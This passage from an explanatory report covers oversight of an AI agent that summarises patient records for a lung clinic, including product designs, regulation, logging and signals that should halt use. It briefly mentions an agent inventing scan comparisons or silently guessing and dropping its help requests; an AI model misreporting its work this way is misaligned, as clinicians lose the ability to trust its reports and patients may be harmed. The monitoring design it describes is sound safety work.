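The lung clinic can make the check shorter and more independent. Before opening the report, the clinician writes down whether the patient takes a blood thinner and when the kidneys were last tested. The report shows each required fact next to the original document, with the date of the agent's last search. For a random sample of patients, a second clinician reads the record without seeing the report. These precautions are sensible, but none of the studies above tested them.

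### Products that limit what the AI may write

A developer can also reduce how much needs checking. Agent One, an imaging platform with AI tools for mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI, separates image analysis from report writing (Farez, *Agent One Technical Report*, 2026). For chest X-rays and brain MRI, models first detect or measure findings, and fixed rules then put the results into a template. This prevents invented comparisons with earlier scans, but a wrong measurement will still appear in the report.

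For mammograms, a model that can read images writes a description, and fixed rules determine whether the report may use it. The software drafts a report only if it has classified the mammogram as negative or benign. Otherwise, the radiologist receives a standard text that leaves the interpretation to them. A physician must review, edit and sign every report.

This design keeps the AI's wording out of the suspicious cases, but if the software wrongly classifies a cancer as benign, the radiologist receives a reassuring draft. The radiologist should therefore read the images before the draft, especially when the draft reports nothing suspicious.

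Aidoc, an imaging software company, takes a broader approach with First Read, an investigational product that interprets images and drafts full reports. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a company study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. The radiologist judging the reports did not know which ones were prepared with First Read.

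The lung clinic's agent could use Agent One's approach. Software would insert the nodule's diameters, the eGFR and their dates into a template. If the record contained conflicting entries about a blood thinner, the agent would show both and leave the biopsy recommendation blank.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if, among other conditions, it does not analyze medical images and clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A tool that finds the cardiology letter and links to it might qualify for the exemption, but one that measures the nodule on a CT scan would not.

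The exemption therefore depends on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning, which is difficult with a long record. For software that does count as a device, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new approval for each update that follows the plan.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an independent body. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient or lead to surgery. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such software, including record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so a developer should check which rules will apply when the product goes on sale.

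In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days, or sooner in the most severe cases.

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for combining a patient's records across visits, so the lung clinic has to set its own limits, even if the product is approved.

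### What to log

The clinic needs enough information to reconstruct any report. Running the agent again is not enough, because the answer may change. In the NHS study, the model's scores were highly consistent across ten identical runs for only 14.2% of patients. For each report, the log should therefore contain:

- the patient the clinician selected and the identifiers on every document the agent opened
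- every search, including those that returned nothing, and the version of each document
- the scans the agent compared and the source of each measurement
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools
- the report itself, the clinician's changes and the reasons for them
- every place where the software saved the result

The last item matters if a report later turns out to be wrong. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes software that runs several imaging models inside a hospital and writes their results back to the image archive.

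The same 2026 paper describes a registry that records the version of each model. If a clinic finds that one version made errors, it can use such a registry and its own log to find the affected reports and correct them before another clinician or agent reads them as evidence.

The agent should also request help in a way that software can count. Eminovic and colleagues told their radiology agents to file a specific request with a dedicated tool whenever the records were insufficient, rather than only mention the problem in their final text. A sudden fall in these requests could mean that the agent has started guessing.

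### Which signals should halt use

The numbers below are examples, and the clinic should set its own before supervised use begins:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A fixed check blocks a document with another patient's details | Investigate the same day |
| Another patient's information reaches a report or chart | Stop all use |
| A report describes growth, but the log shows no earlier scan | Stop scan comparisons |
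| The share of patients with no earlier scan available doubles within a week | Stop scan comparisons and check the connection to the image archive |
| Clinicians change 20 of 100 reports, when they normally change 10 | Pause and review the changes |
| Clinicians change almost nothing for a month | Check whether they still read the sources |
| A report misses a current blood thinner before a biopsy | Stop all use |
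| The model, its instructions or a tool changes | Pause until the new version passes the private test cases and a short silent run |

If clinicians normally change 10% of reports, they would change 20 or more in a set of 100 by chance only about once in 500 sets, while 13 changes would not be unusual.

Clinicians' changes reveal only the errors they notice, so the clinic also needs the random sample of independently read records. If 2% of reports contain a serious error and the clinic checks 30 reports a month, it has a 45% chance of finding at least one serious error in the first month and an 84% chance within three months.

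Routine data may not be a good substitute for this work. In the NHS records, doctors changed patients' medication within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. Counting changed prescriptions would therefore have been almost no help in identifying which reviews had found a problem. User satisfaction is also a weak signal. When people tried Google's personal health agent and two simpler systems, they preferred Google's agent overall in 46.7% of cases, while experts who read the conversations ranked it best in 66.7%. Heydari and colleagues attribute this gap to experts noticing differences in quality that were not immediately apparent to users.

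Suppose the lung clinic's supplier updates the model overnight. The next morning, the software detects the new version number and pauses the agent, and staff prepare the biopsy discussions by hand. On the private test cases, the new version measures nodules more accurately but in two cases misses that the patient has restarted a blood thinner. The clinic goes back to the old version and sends the two failed cases to the supplier.
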